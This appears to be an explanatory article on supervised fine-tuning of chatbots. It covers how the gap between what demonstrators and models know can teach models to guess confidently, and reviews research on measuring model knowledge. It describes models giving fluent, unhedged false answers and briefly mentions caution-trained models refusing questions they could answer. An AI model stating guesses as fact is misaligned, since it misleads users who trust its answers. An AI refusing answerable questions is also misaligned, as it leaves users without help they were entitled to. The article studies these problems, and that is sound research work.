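# Supervised fine-tuning on human-written conversations and the gap between what the demonstrator knows and what the model knows

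## How conversations written by people are used to train a chatbot

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written conversations is a standard way to turn a language model into a chatbot. People write example conversations, often both the user's questions and the assistant's answers, and a developer trains the model to reproduce the answers. Each answer is a demonstration, and the person who wrote it is the demonstrator. SFT is a form of behavior cloning, in which a learner copies a demonstrator's recorded actions, in this case the words they wrote.

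The demonstrator and the model rarely know the same things. The demonstrator may answer a question from memory or after searching the web, and the model then has to produce the same answer without that memory or search. This knowledge mismatch matters because of hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. In the post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) listed the mismatch among the reasons why the chatbot's plausible but wrong answers were hard to fix.

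### What a base model does with a question

A chatbot starts as a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. That training does not single out questions as something to answer. Given a question, the model may answer it, but it may also add another question, as on a worksheet, or four options to choose from, as in an exam, because all of these follow questions on the web.

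Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave examples of output from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts. When asked what a certain list was for in a piece of code, it wrote four lettered options and stopped. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, so the ability was often there. Putting well-chosen examples before the request also helped considerably. Human raters preferred the fine-tuned model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with such examples 71% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore works partly by just cueing the model that an instruction calls for a response.

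A more recent experiment shows that a model can learn the format of an answer without knowing the content. *It's All Training* (2026) describes two small models (600 million parameters), one pre-trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. Neither gave valid answers to multiple-choice questions until the researchers trained it further on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 practice questions, which added about 0.2% to the training computation. The models then answered in the right format, but scored 24.0% and 25.6% on MMLU, a four-option test of academic subjects on which guessing gives 25%.

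### The training objective

Write a conversation as a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and let $m_t$ be 1 if the assistant's side contains token $t$ and 0 if the user's side does. The SFT loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \, \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the token that actually comes next. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make $L$ smaller, which means making the demonstrator's words more probable. The factor $m_t$ is the mask. It drops the user's tokens from the sum, since the aim is a model that writes the assistant's lines, but those tokens stay in the context on which every later prediction depends. The training run in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) is a current example of the practice, with 200,000 conversations and a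 loss on the assistant's responses only.

In an example conversation, the user asks for the capital of Australia, and the trainer, writing as the assistant, replies "Canberra". The user then asks who designed the city, and the trainer replies "Walter Burley Griffin". Suppose each word is one token and a special token closes each reply. The probabilities below are invented.

| Reply | Token | Probability $p$ | $-\ln p$ |
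|---|---|---|---|
| First | Canberra | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| First | end of reply | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Second | Walter | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| Second | Burley | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| Second | Griffin | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| Second | end of reply | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The loss is about 3.70, and four fifths of it comes from "Walter". The two questions add nothing, however low a probability the model gave their wording. "Burley" and "Griffin" add little because the model predicts them after seeing the trainer's "Walter", and during SFT it never has to continue from a wrong start of its own.

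The correction is also larger for tokens the model gave a lower probability. The derivative of $-\ln p$ with respect to the model's raw score for the right token is $p - 1$, so the upward push is 0.95 on "Walter" and only 0.20 on "Canberra". A probability of 0.05 can have different causes, but the loss on "Walter" is 2.996 whether the model has seen Griffin's name many times and favoured a full sentence beginning with "The city", or has never seen the name in connection with Canberra.

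### The trainers and their instructions

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce training data for InstructGPT, recruiting them through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank model outputs much as the researchers did, and write good responses to delicate prompts. The researchers also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. None of these criteria tested factual knowledge. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, roughly three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each). Almost nine in ten held a bachelor's or master's degree, and none had a doctorate.

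The SFT set held 12,725 training prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of them, and the rest came from customers who tried early versions of the model in OpenAI's web interface. The contractors' answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens on their own prompts and 39 on the customers'. Multiplying the mean lengths by the counts gives roughly 620,000 tokens of demonstrations, including validation examples. The contractors typed less than that, because the researchers built several training examples from one instruction by sampling different sets of its worked question-and-answer pairs.

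They then made 16 passes over this small set to train GPT-3. Its predictions on held-out demonstrations began getting worse after the first pass, but they kept going because further passes raised human ratings. For the largest model, SFT took a little over 0.1% as much computation as pre-training.

The researchers asked contractors to work out what the user intended, skip requests that were too unclear, and keep unstated aims such as truthfulness in mind. When these aims conflicted, contractors labelling training data were to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed that order for its final evaluations, and the long instructions printed in the paper are the ones given to evaluators. The researchers left refusal training to later work. A contractor following the training rule would probably rather supply an answer than write "I don't know", though the paper doesn't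 report how often either happened.

For ChatGPT, later in 2022, OpenAI collected demonstrations in the form of conversations. Its trainers played both the user and the assistant, with model-written suggestions to help them compose their responses. OpenAI then converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form and mixed it with the new conversations. The launch post doesn't include the number of trainers or conversations, and the 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT. Even in 2022, the demonstrations may not have been entirely human-written, because trainers could adopt, correct or ignore the model's suggestions. The post doesn't include how often they did each.

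Two open collections followed in 2023. One of them, *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023), contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers. The messages form branching trees, over 10,000 of them fully annotated. According to *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024), writing an opening prompt and adding a reply, as prompter or as assistant, were separate tasks, so one volunteer could answer another's question. Volunteers could therefore meet questions they had no answer to, which a ChatGPT trainer who played both sides could avoid.

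The second collection, Dolly, has more than 15,000 prompts and responses written by employees of the data-software company Databricks. Databricks told them to use no source on the web except Wikipedia. Most data sets include less information than this about where their answers came from. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), there were close to 5,000 writers in 40 countries, and the company's chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, conceded that very few were doctors or musicians.

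### What a transcript leaves out

A finished transcript contains the trainer's answer but usually doesn't record where it came from. A trainer who writes "Walter Burley Griffin" when asked who designed Canberra may have grown up in the city, looked him up in an encyclopedia a moment earlier, or half-remembered the surname and worked out the rest. The tokens are the same in all three cases, and so is the loss. Dolly's rule about Wikipedia applies to the whole collection, so it doesn't show which employees looked up which answers.

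The gap is widest for closed-book questions, which are factual questions answered without supplied text or search. It is smaller when a question comes with a passage, because the trainer and the model read the same text. OpenAI's labels are confusing because Ouyang and colleagues filed "Who built the statue of liberty?" under "open QA" and used "closed QA" mainly for questions that came with a passage or a list of facts. Open QA made up 12.4% of the customer prompts in a sample they categorized, and closed QA 2.6%. Another of their illustrative prompts asks the assistant to look up "cowboy" on Google and give the results. If a contractor ran that search, the training example would contain a list of search results, even though the model had no way to search.

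The same paper measured hallucination only in the easier case, on tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain no information beyond the input. Raters found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. We can infer little from these figures about closed-book questions, which have no input to check against.

A model that lacks the answer to a closed-book question can also abstain, or decline to answer. Demonstrations can include abstentions, and a prompt can ask for them. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" when uncertain, and InstructGPT did so more readily than GPT-3. Writing a fitting abstention into a demonstration is harder, because trainers know which questions they can't answer themselves but not which ones the model can't.

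### The two stages after SFT

SFT was the first of three stages for both InstructGPT and ChatGPT. In the second, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI fitted a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. For each pair of responses, the reward model's loss is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and $\sigma$ converts their difference into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other. In the third stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the SFT model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the model toward higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),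 since the scores are based on people's comparisons. Unlike SFT, RLHF corrects text the model itself wrote, so it has at least a chance to penalize the model's false claims.

### When another model writes the answers

Developers who publish their recipes now get most demonstrations from other models, usually because of cost. *Grove MoE* (2025), for example, started from one to two million examples, some of them human-written, and expanded the set with new prompts and with responses sampled from several language models, because human data was scarce and expensive. Other developers' practices are harder to establish because, as *Tulu 3* (2024) points out, the makers of most successful models disclose little about their training data.

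*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the fine-tuning data for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The SFT set for the version that answers directly has 2,152,112 prompts, of which 7,132 came from OpenAssistant. Even if all of those kept their volunteers' answers, they would make up only a third of one percent of the set. Other parts, such as the multilingual collection Aya, probably contain more human writing. The team replaced answers inherited from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from the newer GPT-4.1. For the version that reasons at length before answering, it used the model DeepSeek R1 to write new responses to OpenAssistant's prompts. People still supply many of the prompts, including over 300,000 from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats.

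Nearly all the demonstrators named in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) are models, including gpt-oss-120b, MiniMax 2.5, GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Human authorship has become a selling point. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* introduces its 10,000 examples by skilled annotators as "an instruction dataset that wasn't generated by GPTs".

Some developers have moved the demonstrations into pre-training. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns ordinary documents into billions of synthetic instruction-and-answer pairs and trains a model on them from the start, so the model is never a base model in the strict sense.

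Using a teacher model to write the conversations doesn't remove the knowledge mismatch, because the loss is the same and the demonstrator is still not the student. The teacher has facts from its own training data, and it may also have tools. Ettinger and colleagues collected web-search demonstrations from an agent running on GPT-5 with access to Google. These improve on a human trainer's transcript in one respect, since they include the searches and results, so the student can learn to search. But the teacher's reasoning is often removed. The Olmo team deleted it from examples that they reused for the direct-answer model, and the 200,000 conversations in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* also had their reasoning removed. The student then has to produce the conclusion without the steps, much as it would if a human trainer had worked something out without writing it down.

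A single demonstration also cannot match what every model knows. The reasoning versions of Olmo 3 came in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and were trained on almost the same SFT prompts. On PopQA, a closed-book test that includes many obscure subjects, the finished 7-billion model scored 23.7 and the 32-billion model, which was trained for longer, scored 30.9. Even though both models trained on much the same text, an answer that the larger one already knew may be new to the smaller one.

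## What it means to say that a model knows a fact

Whether a demonstration goes beyond a model's knowledge depends on how you test the model. A model may answer correctly with one prompt and incorrectly with another, get the answer right once in a hundred tries, or recognize a correct answer that it never writes. Researchers have defined "knows" in several ways, and a model can know a fact under one definition but not under another.

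### Sampling the model's answers

By the simplest definition, a model knows an answer if it gives that answer when asked. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues turned this idea into a test called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They used it to sort questions before fine-tuning PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection made by turning entries in the Wikidata database into questions with fixed wording, such as "Where was [E] born?"

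A base model may not answer a bare question, so each prompt began with four solved questions of the same type. The choice of these four affects the answer, so the researchers used ten random sets. For each set they recorded one greedy answer, in which the model takes the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, in which it sometimes takes a less probable one. That makes 170 answers per question. The temperature $T$ controls how much randomness there is, with $T=0$ for greedy answers and $T=0.5$ for sampled ones. The quantity $P_{\text{Correct}}$ is then the fraction of correct answers at each setting:

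$$P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0) = \frac{\text{correct greedy answers}}{10}, \qquad P_{\text{Correct}}(T>0) = \frac{\text{correct sampled answers}}{160}$$

The two fractions place each question in one of four categories. The examples are real ones from PaLM 2-S.

| Category | Rule | Example and expected answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
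| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers report these shares for EntityQuestions, but their counts for the training questions come to 24, 25, 17 and 34%. They don't explain the small difference.

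To classify a question by hand, suppose we ask a model who designed Canberra and expect "Walter Burley Griffin". The answers below are invented.

| Prompt | Greedy answer | Correct out of 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edwin Lutyens | 0 |
| 2 | Walter Burley Griffin | 9 |
| 3 | Edwin Lutyens | 1 |
| 4 | Walter Burley Griffin | 11 |
| 5 | Frederick Law Olmsted | 0 |
| 6 | Edwin Lutyens | 2 |
| 7 | Walter Burley Griffin | 8 |
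| 8 | Walter Griffin | 4 |
| 9 | Edwin Lutyens | 0 |
| 10 | Eliel Saarinen | 1 |

Three of the ten greedy answers are correct, so $P_{\text{Correct}}(T=0)$ is 0.3 and the question is MaybeKnown. The 36 correct samples (0.225 of the total) don't affect the category, because samples count only when every greedy answer is wrong. If prompts 2, 4 and 7 had also produced "Edwin Lutyens", the question would be WeaklyKnown. If there had also been no correct samples, it would be Unknown.

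"Walter Griffin" counts as wrong because the researchers required an exact match with the expected answer. They checked 100 answers that failed to match and found that 90 really were wrong. Six were paraphrases, and four were more or less specific than the expected answer. On the Benedict question, a model that answered "Minnesota" would get no credit, even though Hubbard County is in Minnesota.

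Chance also affects the labels. If a model has a 1% chance of writing the correct answer on each draw, 160 independent draws will miss it about one time in five. A correct guess can also count as knowledge. About 5% of the training questions that asked which country something was in were labeled Unknown, compared with 53% of those that asked where someone was born. Countries are often easy to guess from a name, so I wouldn't attribute all of that gap to knowledge.

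Gekhman and colleagues checked the labels by fine-tuning the model on other questions and testing it again. The model then answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown questions correctly. But this check also relies on the model's answers, so a fact that the model stores but never produces would look Unknown both times.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used these labels with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They kept only the HighlyKnown and Unknown questions, which avoids the doubtful cases in between. From here on, an example (a question and its answer) is known if the base model answers the question correctly at least once under repeated sampling, and unknown if it never does.

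### Asking the model whether it knows

Sampling takes a lot of compute, and labelling the whole collection took more than 15 million model runs. Getting an estimate from the model itself takes less. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried two ways of doing this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer and measured the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False". For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly.

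The researchers also used sampling to create the training data for P(IK). They drew 30 answers to each trivia question, and if 20 were correct, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The model therefore learned to predict approximately $P_{\text{Correct}}$. They scored the predictions by how often a question the model could usually answer received a higher P(IK) than one it couldn't, where 0.5 is chance. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, scored 0.864 on new trivia questions. On a story-completion task, it scored only 0.606, and its estimates were consistently far too low. Training on examples of that task and others raised the score to 0.853. Self-estimates are therefore most useful on questions like those in the training data.

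P(IK) may also partly measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, so at least some of the signal was specific to the model. A high P(IK) also need not mean knowledge. If you ask for a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks at random will be right about three quarters of the time.

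You can use P(True) instead of SliCK by showing the model the correct answer and treating a low score as Unknown. Gekhman and colleagues tried this, and after fine-tuning, the model could answer more of the questions that P(True) had marked Unknown than of those that SliCK had marked Unknown. They call the comparison preliminary.

A model's statements about its own knowledge can also contradict its answers. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but wrote that it did not know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" In another example, the model wrote that it did not know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer to the "Do you know" version. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that the inconsistency happens but not how often.

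### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

A model may hold information about a fact in its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token, without ever writing the fact down. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such hidden knowledge with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations for a question and a candidate answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. They defined knowledge as ranking correct answers above wrong ones:

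$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer}}$$

The score can be the probability of writing the answer, P(True), or the probe's output, so $K$ can be used to compare all three. The researchers did this on about 1,700 EntityQuestions questions, chosen to be hard to guess, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, $K$ was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

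One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. Gemma gave "Volvo", which also counted as correct, a probability of 0.012, and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked three of them correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. SliCK's exact-match rule would have marked every sample wrong.

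In 56% of questions, the models failed to give a correct answer in any of 1,000 samples. In about one in eight of those cases, or 7.2% of all questions, the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. But the researchers had to supply the correct answer themselves, and a perfect ranking doesn't require much confidence. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, and it ranked "Volvo" above "BMW Group" with scores of 0.080 and 0.065. A probe also learns from answers labelled by people or other models, so some of its success may come from that training. To limit this, the team kept the test facts out of the probe's training data.

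Another way to find stored facts is to recreate the setting in which the model probably learned them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the source text up to where the answer appeared. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually completed it, or usually answered a question placed after the passage. They counted it as known only if the model, without the passage, usually gave correct answers to each of four questions, two in the original direction and two reversed. A model might correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name the band that played its first gig there. SliCK would label those two questions separately, so the same fact could be HighlyKnown in one direction and Unknown in the other.

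GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. The failures were concentrated in obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and could directly recall 63.3% of those it encoded. For the most-visited pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. The researchers tried to exclude facts that the passage revealed, though a model could still infer some from clues. Wikipedia is also an easy case for storage because developers are likely to include it in pre-training, so the figures may be lower for facts found only in less prominent places.

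### What reasoning does to the label Unknown

In SliCK's four solved questions, a short answer directly follows each question, so the model has no chance to write anything first. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and this can change what they recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with reasoning off and on, drawing up to 100 answers per question each way. Reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model and collection they tried, and nearly doubled it in some cases for Qwen3-32B. The parameters were the same and search was off, so the extra correct answers must have come from information the model already had, or from better guesses.

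Most of the questions involved a single fact, so there was little to work out. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on EntityQuestions rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Related facts also helped. Without reasoning, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal, but it found the right one after listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the researchers supplied the list but left out the statement that revealed the answer.

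The model can also make up the related facts. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of reasoning traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of those with at least one false fact. Harder questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most a fifth of those it had not encoded. This is good evidence that the benefit of reasoning depends on what the model has stored, although a model without the fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

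An Unknown label from SliCK therefore means that the model never gave the expected answer immediately in 170 tries with these prompts. Some of these facts are missing from the model, and a demonstration may add them. Others are stored but weren't recalled, and a demonstration may only make them easier to recall. The label doesn't distinguish the two cases. Kaplan and colleagues used only models without built-in reasoning, so the further question of which facts reasoning would have recovered doesn't apply to their labels.

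For a model that will reason, a developer could sample answers with reasoning on, but the result then depends on how well the model reasons about its own memory. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't use this skill as well as they can by default, and that RL can improve it. A question that is Unknown could therefore become known without the model learning any new fact. The choice of test also depends on the format of the demonstration. If the trainer's reply is just "Walter Burley Griffin", SFT trains the model to predict "Walter" straight after the question, so sampling an immediate answer is the closer test, even for a model that could have reached the name by reasoning.

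### Comparing the demonstrator with the model

Once we can test what the model knows, we can compare its knowledge with the demonstrator's. In the table below, the model is PaLM 2-S and the demonstrator is an imaginary trainer who grew up in Hubbard County. The entries for Benedict and Science of Mind follow SliCK's labels, and the other two are assumptions.

| | Model knows | Model does not know |
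|---|---|---|
| **Demonstrator knows** | What is the capital of Australia? | Where is Benedict located? |
| **Demonstrator does not know** | Who founded Science of Mind? | What did Walter Burley Griffin eat on the day he began his plan for Canberra? |

The questions about Benedict and Science of Mind both have a knowledge mismatch, because the trainer knows more than the model about the first and less about the second. The comparison uses what the trainer knew when writing the reply, so a trainer who looks up Ernest Holmes first removes the mismatch on the Science of Mind question. Changing the model or the test can move a question between columns. MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown questions don't fit neatly in either column.

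A demonstrator who knows more than the model may owe the advantage to any of these:

- Memory, as with the trainer who has lived near Benedict.
- Search, as with a trainer from elsewhere who finds Hubbard County in an encyclopedia.
- Unstated context. Several American towns are called Benedict, and a trainer who wrote the question knows which one it refers to. A model could know where all of them are and still give the wrong answer.
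- Better reasoning. A trainer could list the kings of Nepal on paper and count to the tenth.

SliCK could return Unknown in all four cases. In the last three, though, the model might succeed if the prompt included the encyclopedia entry, the name of the state or the list of kings. Kadavath and colleagues saw something similar with P(IK), which rose when they added relevant source text to the prompt, though they had trained it only on questions without such text.

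## Why copying well-informed answers can teach a model to guess

A trainer who grew up near Benedict can correctly say where it is, even when the model couldn't have. SFT then makes that answer more probable, which may teach the model where Benedict is. It may also teach the model to answer such questions confidently whether or not it knows. Several researchers have argued that this habit of guessing is a cause of hallucination.

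### How the argument developed

The AI researcher Leo Gao made an early version of this argument about language models in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). Gao imagined a demonstrator who has more common sense than the model and so rarely has to ask about everyday matters. A model trained on the demonstrations will ask just as rarely, even though it needs to ask more often. When it lacks a piece of information, copying the demonstrator means guessing it and then acting as confidently as if the model had observed it.

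In theory, a developer could prevent this by putting everything the demonstrator knows into the model's context. Gao thought this was impractical because people leave so much unstated. If the developer forgets something, the model guesses and gives no sign that anything was missing. In Gao's words, the method "fails silently". The post also covers models that know more than the demonstrator, and models that are better or worse at mental arithmetic.

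OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a reporter who tried it for MIT Technology Review (2022) found that it still made things up. In its launch post, OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. The first was that nothing during RL reliably separated true answers from false ones. The second was that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The third was the knowledge mismatch, since the best answer for a model depends on what the model itself knows. The post also cites a 2022 paper on reward models by Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, so the team probably knew Gao's argument.

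Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on ChatGPT, gave a fuller version in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he compared the facts in a language model to a knowledge graph, or network of linked facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that turns those facts into answers. Suppose the training data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already has that fact, it learns only to give the correct answer. Suppose the data also include a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If that fact isn't in the model's graph, the model learns to make up answers when it doesn't know them, even though the answer in the training data is true.

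Schulman expected the same problem when another model writes the demonstrations. His example was Alpaca, a recipe for fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's output. He predicted that the small model would learn to follow instructions but would also hallucinate more, because it has fewer facts to draw on.

He also divided hallucinations into wrong guesses and what he called pattern completion, in which a model fails to express doubt, accepts a false premise or continues an earlier mistake. The ChatGPT launch post gives an example of a false premise. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506.

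The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg had wondered why developers used RL at all, since demonstrations seemed like they should be enough. One common reason was that SFT penalizes a model for wording a correct answer differently from the demonstrator, but he didn't find this convincing because SFT worked well in practice. Schulman's argument did convince him. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated it at greater length and specified which questions it covers. He divided queries into three kinds:

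- Text-grounded queries supply a text and ask for something based on it, such as a summary or translation.
- Knowledge-seeking queries ask for a true answer from the model's own knowledge, such as the common causes of flu.
- Creative queries ask for something invented, such as a story.

The argument is about knowledge-seeking queries. One reader replied that InstructGPT's hallucination figures contradict it, but those figures come from tasks with supplied text.

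### The argument in five premises

These authors don't all lay out the argument in the same way, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. The demonstrator writes an answer using some knowledge, $z$.
2. The model doesn't have $z$.
3. The model can lower its loss by giving an answer of the right form, even without $z$.
4. The model carries this habit over to new questions.
5. The people writing the demonstrations don't know which answers the model lacks, so they can't avoid those questions.

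If all of these hold, a fine-tuned model will answer questions in the same confident style whether or not it knows the answer, and trainers can't prevent this by checking their facts more carefully.

### What the best imitator does

Let $x$ be a question and $y$ a reply. The demonstrator writes $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x, z)$, which depends on what they know. The model has only the question, so it must use a single set of probabilities, $q(y \mid x)$, whatever $z$ happens to be. Finally, let $p(z \mid x)$ be the probability of each possible $z$ given the question and everything else the model knows. The expected loss is

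$$L(q) = -\sum_z p(z \mid x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z) \log q(y \mid x)$$

Since $q$ doesn't depend on $z$, we can add up the demonstrator's probabilities over $z$ first:

$$L(q) = -\sum_y \bar{\pi}(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x), \qquad \bar{\pi}(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x, z)$$

This loss equals the entropy of $\bar{\pi}$, which the model can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\bar{\pi}$ to $q$. The divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is never negative and is zero only when they match, so the best imitator has $q = \bar{\pi}$. That imitator gives each reply the probability that the demonstrator would give it, averaged over everything the demonstrator might know.

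*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proved this result for agents in simulated worlds whose teachers can see more than the agents can. A year later, *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) used the same formula for sequence models. It pointed out that choosing a reply from $\bar{\pi}$ is equivalent to picking one possible $z$ at random and then doing what the expert would do if that $z$ were true, which is the same guess that Gao described.

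Suppose a model doesn't know the name of the Han Solo film and considers four titles possible. The probabilities and two of the titles are invented.

| Title | Probability $p$ | Chance of writing it and being right, $p^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue One | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| The Smuggler | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Solo | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Kessel | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A demonstrator who knows the title writes "The film is" and then the title. The best imitator therefore writes "The film is Rogue One" 40% of the time, "The film is The Smuggler" 30% of the time, and so on. If the probabilities are accurate, an imitator that samples its answers this way will be right 30% of the time across many similar questions (the sum of the last column), while one that always writes the most likely title will be right 40% of the time. On this question, however, the most likely title is wrong, and sampling gives the correct one only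 20% of the time.

The imitator also never writes "I don't know". The demonstrator knows the title in all four possible cases, so the average probability of that reply is zero. If demonstrators had abstained on 5% of such questions because they didn't know the answer, the imitator would also abstain on 5%, even if the model lacked the answer to far more of them.

A model with more knowledge would make fewer mistakes. If it assigned a probability of 0.97 to one title and 0.01 to each of the others, it would be right about 94% of the time when sampling, but it would state the wrong titles just as flatly. This is why Gao expected the problem to persist even in superhuman models.

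In Poisoned Doors, an example from Weihs and colleagues, a student loses reward because it never learns the safe option. One of four doors is locked by a code and always has a reward of 1 behind it. Of the other three, one has a reward of 2 and two have a penalty of 2, and their positions change each time. The teacher knows which door has the reward of 2 and goes straight to it. A student that copies the teacher without this knowledge opens one of the three unlocked doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. It could have earned 1 each time by learning the code, but the teacher never had a reason to use that door, just as a well-informed trainer has no reason to write "I don't know".

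### Why giving an answer lowers the loss

We can use the same example to check that the loss falls even if the model learns nothing about films. Let $f$ be the probability that a base model answers with one of the four titles at all, rather than continuing in some other way. If it divides $f$ among the titles in the proportions above, its expected loss is

$$-\ln f + 1.28$$

where 1.28 is the entropy of the four probabilities. With $f$ at 0.5 the loss is 1.97, and with $f$ at 0.99 it is 1.29. Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from learning to answer. If the model then moved half its probability to "I don't know", the loss would go back up to 1.97, because the demonstrator never gave that reply.

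Kadavath and colleagues found that a model may have some internal signal of whether it knows an answer. But if the demonstrator always answers, the model can't reduce its loss by using that signal to decide when to abstain. It can use the signal only to choose which answer to give.

### Calibrated probabilities and overconfident wording

Gao wrote that behavior cloning doesn't encourage calibration. Schulman seems to have held the opposite view in an interview on the podcast Talk RL. He said that language models' next-token predictions are generally well calibrated because of how developers train them, meaning that tokens a model gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

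Both statements can be true because one is about token probabilities and the other is about finished sentences. After "The film is", the imitator gives four titles probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Over many similar questions, a title with probability 0.4 is the demonstrator's title 40% of the time, so the token probabilities are calibrated. But users usually see only the finished sentence, which expresses no doubt. Sentences of this form were nearly always true in the demonstrations, but on questions like this one, only 30% of the imitator's are true.

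Calibrated wording would be something like "It may be Rogue One, but I'm not sure". A demonstrator who knows the title wouldn't write that, so SFT doesn't make it more likely. In the Talk RL interview, Schulman was still fairly optimistic about getting models to express uncertainty in longer answers. He thought they had the information they needed, since they are calibrated on single tokens, and doing it about as well as people do didn't seem insurmountable to him.

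### What happens after the guess

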